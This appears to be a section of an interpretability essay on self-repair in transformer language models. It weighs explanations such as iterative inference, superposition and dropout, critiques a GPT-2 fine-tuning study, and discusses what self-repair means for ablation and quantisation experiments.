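Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream holds an estimate of the final prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head fails to correct an error, a later head that can perform the same function corrects it. They looked for evidence by adding a head's own output back into its input. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium then contributed less, as expected if its output also signals that the error has been corrected. Other heads contributed more, which fits the hypothesis less well. The hypothesis also has trouble with circuits whose heads depend on one another in sequence, since a later layer may not be able to redo an intermediate step before the heads that need it.

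McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another possible cause in a parenthesis, but they don't propose a mechanism. Superposition means that a network represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and writing one feature slightly disturbs others. One guess is that later components might learn to cancel these disturbances. Ablating the source would then leave them with nothing to cancel, and the change in their output would look like negative feedback.

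### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the name task

One later experiment appears to support dropout as an explanation. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences of the name task and measured the self-repair of name mover 9.9 during fine-tuning. Self-repair grew roughly linearly, then changed abruptly. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthens self-repair, and hypothesise that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible.

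It is unclear whether dropout was active. They list the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and optimiser, but no dropout rate. Hugging Face's GPT-2 has a default rate of 0.1, but the library switches dropout off when it loads a trained model, and the training code has to switch it back on. They also didn't report any runs with a different dropout rate, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of dropout from that of further training.

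The result has simpler explanations. The average logit difference between the two names rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data and to 26.8 after a hundred. Self-repair measured in logits will tend to rise with it, even if later components restore the same share of each head's direct effect. Normalisation alone would produce more self-repair, since a 2% rescaling adds about 0.07 to a difference of 3.6 and 0.54 to one of 26.8.

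The other changes that Chhabra and colleagues report don't point to dormant backups either. The contribution of backup head 10.10 rose from 0.4 to 1.8 with nothing ablated, so it had become another head that always supplies the answer. The negative name movers also grew stronger, which leaves more suppression to be removed when other heads are ablated. Although the model had more self-repair after fine-tuning, ablating the original groups of heads changed the logit difference more than it had before.

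A useful follow-up would be to fine-tune two copies of the model, one with dropout and one without, and compare the share of the direct effect that each restores.

### What self-repair means for ablation studies

McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because its total effect is small. They even suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. Suppose head A has a direct effect of 1.0 and later components restore 80% of it, while head B has a direct effect of 0.3 and no repair. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.2 and ablating B lowers it by 0.3, so ranking the heads by damage puts B above A, even though A has the larger direct effect. Each removal also changes what the remaining components do, which complicates searches that ablate components one after another.

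Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only identify which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so one of them will often still stand out even when repair hides most of its effect. A study can still miss a component when repair is complete or when the component is near the threshold for inclusion.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing direct and total effects, since a large gap shows that later components have responded. They can also ablate components in groups, which exposes backups that single ablations miss.

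The kind of ablation also matters. Rushing and Nanda advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed, though fixing it leaves the other sources of repair in place. Mean ablation can fall outside the natural range of doses. Ahmad and colleagues found that it did so on 40% of sentence pairs for name mover 9.6 and 8% for 9.9.

The same difficulty affects tests of compressed models. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, deliberately using a crude method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Measuring only the output would therefore capture about a third of the damage to the heads. In a larger model, with less repair, the same damage would lower the logit difference more.

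Choosing a model trained without dropout does not avoid self-repair. On the name task, Pythia-410M recovered all of a 0.5-logit drop, and Pythia-12B recovered about a quarter of it.
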